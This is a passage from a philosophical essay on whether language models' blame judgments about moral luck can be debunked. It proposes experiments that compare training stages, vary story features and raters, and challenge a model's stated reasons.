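The first step of a debunking argument is a claim about what caused a judgment. Researchers can test this claim for a language model by comparing versions from different stages of training. Developers can also retrain the model with one suspected cause removed, which nobody can do with human evolution.

Suppose a base model understands the flood story and blames the two farm owners equally, but starts to blame the unlucky one more after preference training. Researchers could examine the answers raters preferred. If those answers never discussed luck but regularly used harsh language about deaths, the model may have learned a way of speaking. If the base model already blamed the unlucky owner more, the source would be human writing in general, which contains gossip and sensational news reports as well as careful arguments on both sides.

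The training stage at which an asymmetry appears doesn't show whether it is a mistake, because fine-tuning can correct an error from pretraining as easily as it can add one. Raimondi and colleagues' comparison therefore leaves open whether the side-effect effect is a bias.

A more direct test is to change the moral feature, keep whatever triggers the raters' habits the same, and see whether the model's judgment changes. Suppose raters tend to prefer harsh answers whenever someone dies. In most training stories, deaths and negligence go together, so a model could learn to respond to either. Researchers could write two versions of the flood story in which the same workers die, but Ms Russel ignores a flood warning in one and receives no warning in the other. A model that had learned to recognise negligence would blame her less when she had no warning, while one that had learned only the raters'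 habit would blame her equally in both versions.

Researchers could also keep the stories the same and change the raters, for example by fine-tuning the same base model again on answers from people who had seen both endings. If the extra blame for the unlucky owner disappeared, it must have depended on the earlier raters' preferences. That would not show that the extra blame was an error, because a pupil's beliefs also depend on who teaches them. Researchers would still need to know whether the earlier raters were responding to what Ms Russel deserved. An argument against the model's judgment therefore often becomes an argument about the human judgment it copied.

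A model's reasons for its rating may help here. Kahane distinguishes a justification that comes to support a belief from a rationalisation produced by the same bias as the belief. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests models' arguments by challenging particular steps, on the theory that an imitation of reasoning should fail when challenged. Suppose a model blames Ms Russel heavily because she "ignored an obvious risk". A researcher could point out that an expert had put the risk at 5% and that she had received no warning. If the model drops this reason but keeps its rating, the rating probably didn't depend on that reason. The researcher should also raise some bad objections, because a model that accepts every objection isn't reasoning well either.

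### Who decides which features matter?

The flood-warning test assumes that negligence is morally relevant and that the raters' reaction to deaths is a habit. Someone who agrees with Hartman would say that the deaths matter too, so a model that ignored them would be mistaken. The training history can show that deaths influence the model's ratings, but not whether they should, so this test also requires deciding beforehand which features matter.

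Researchers can start with cases on which both sides of the dispute about luck agree, such as Grace's. They can look for influences that cause a model to misjudge these cases, then check whether the same influences produce its answers in disputed ones.

For example, a model might blame a careful driver more when the story describes the victim's injuries in gruesome detail. Even people who believe in moral luck can call that an error, because they think blame should depend on the injury, not on how graphically the story describes it. If the model's extra blame for John vanished when the story mentioned the injury in a few plain words, those people should give that extra blame no weight. If it remained, gruesome detail could not explain it away, and the disagreement about moral luck would continue.

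A model's success in cases where people agree about blame is only limited evidence that it judges disputed cases correctly. A model that handles intention perfectly may still have copied a human mistake about luck.

Street would question the agreed cases as well. She argues that we can only test our values against other values we hold. If evolution has distorted nearly all of them, the ones we test against are probably distorted too. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, responds that the realist has a tenable reply whether we assume a particular normative claim is true or false.

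Researchers who test models can similarly start by assuming that a poisoner deserves more blame than someone who made an innocent mistake. A sceptic may doubt even this, but that doubt applies to every judgment of blame, whether a model or a person makes it, including the judgment that John and Paul deserve the same blame.
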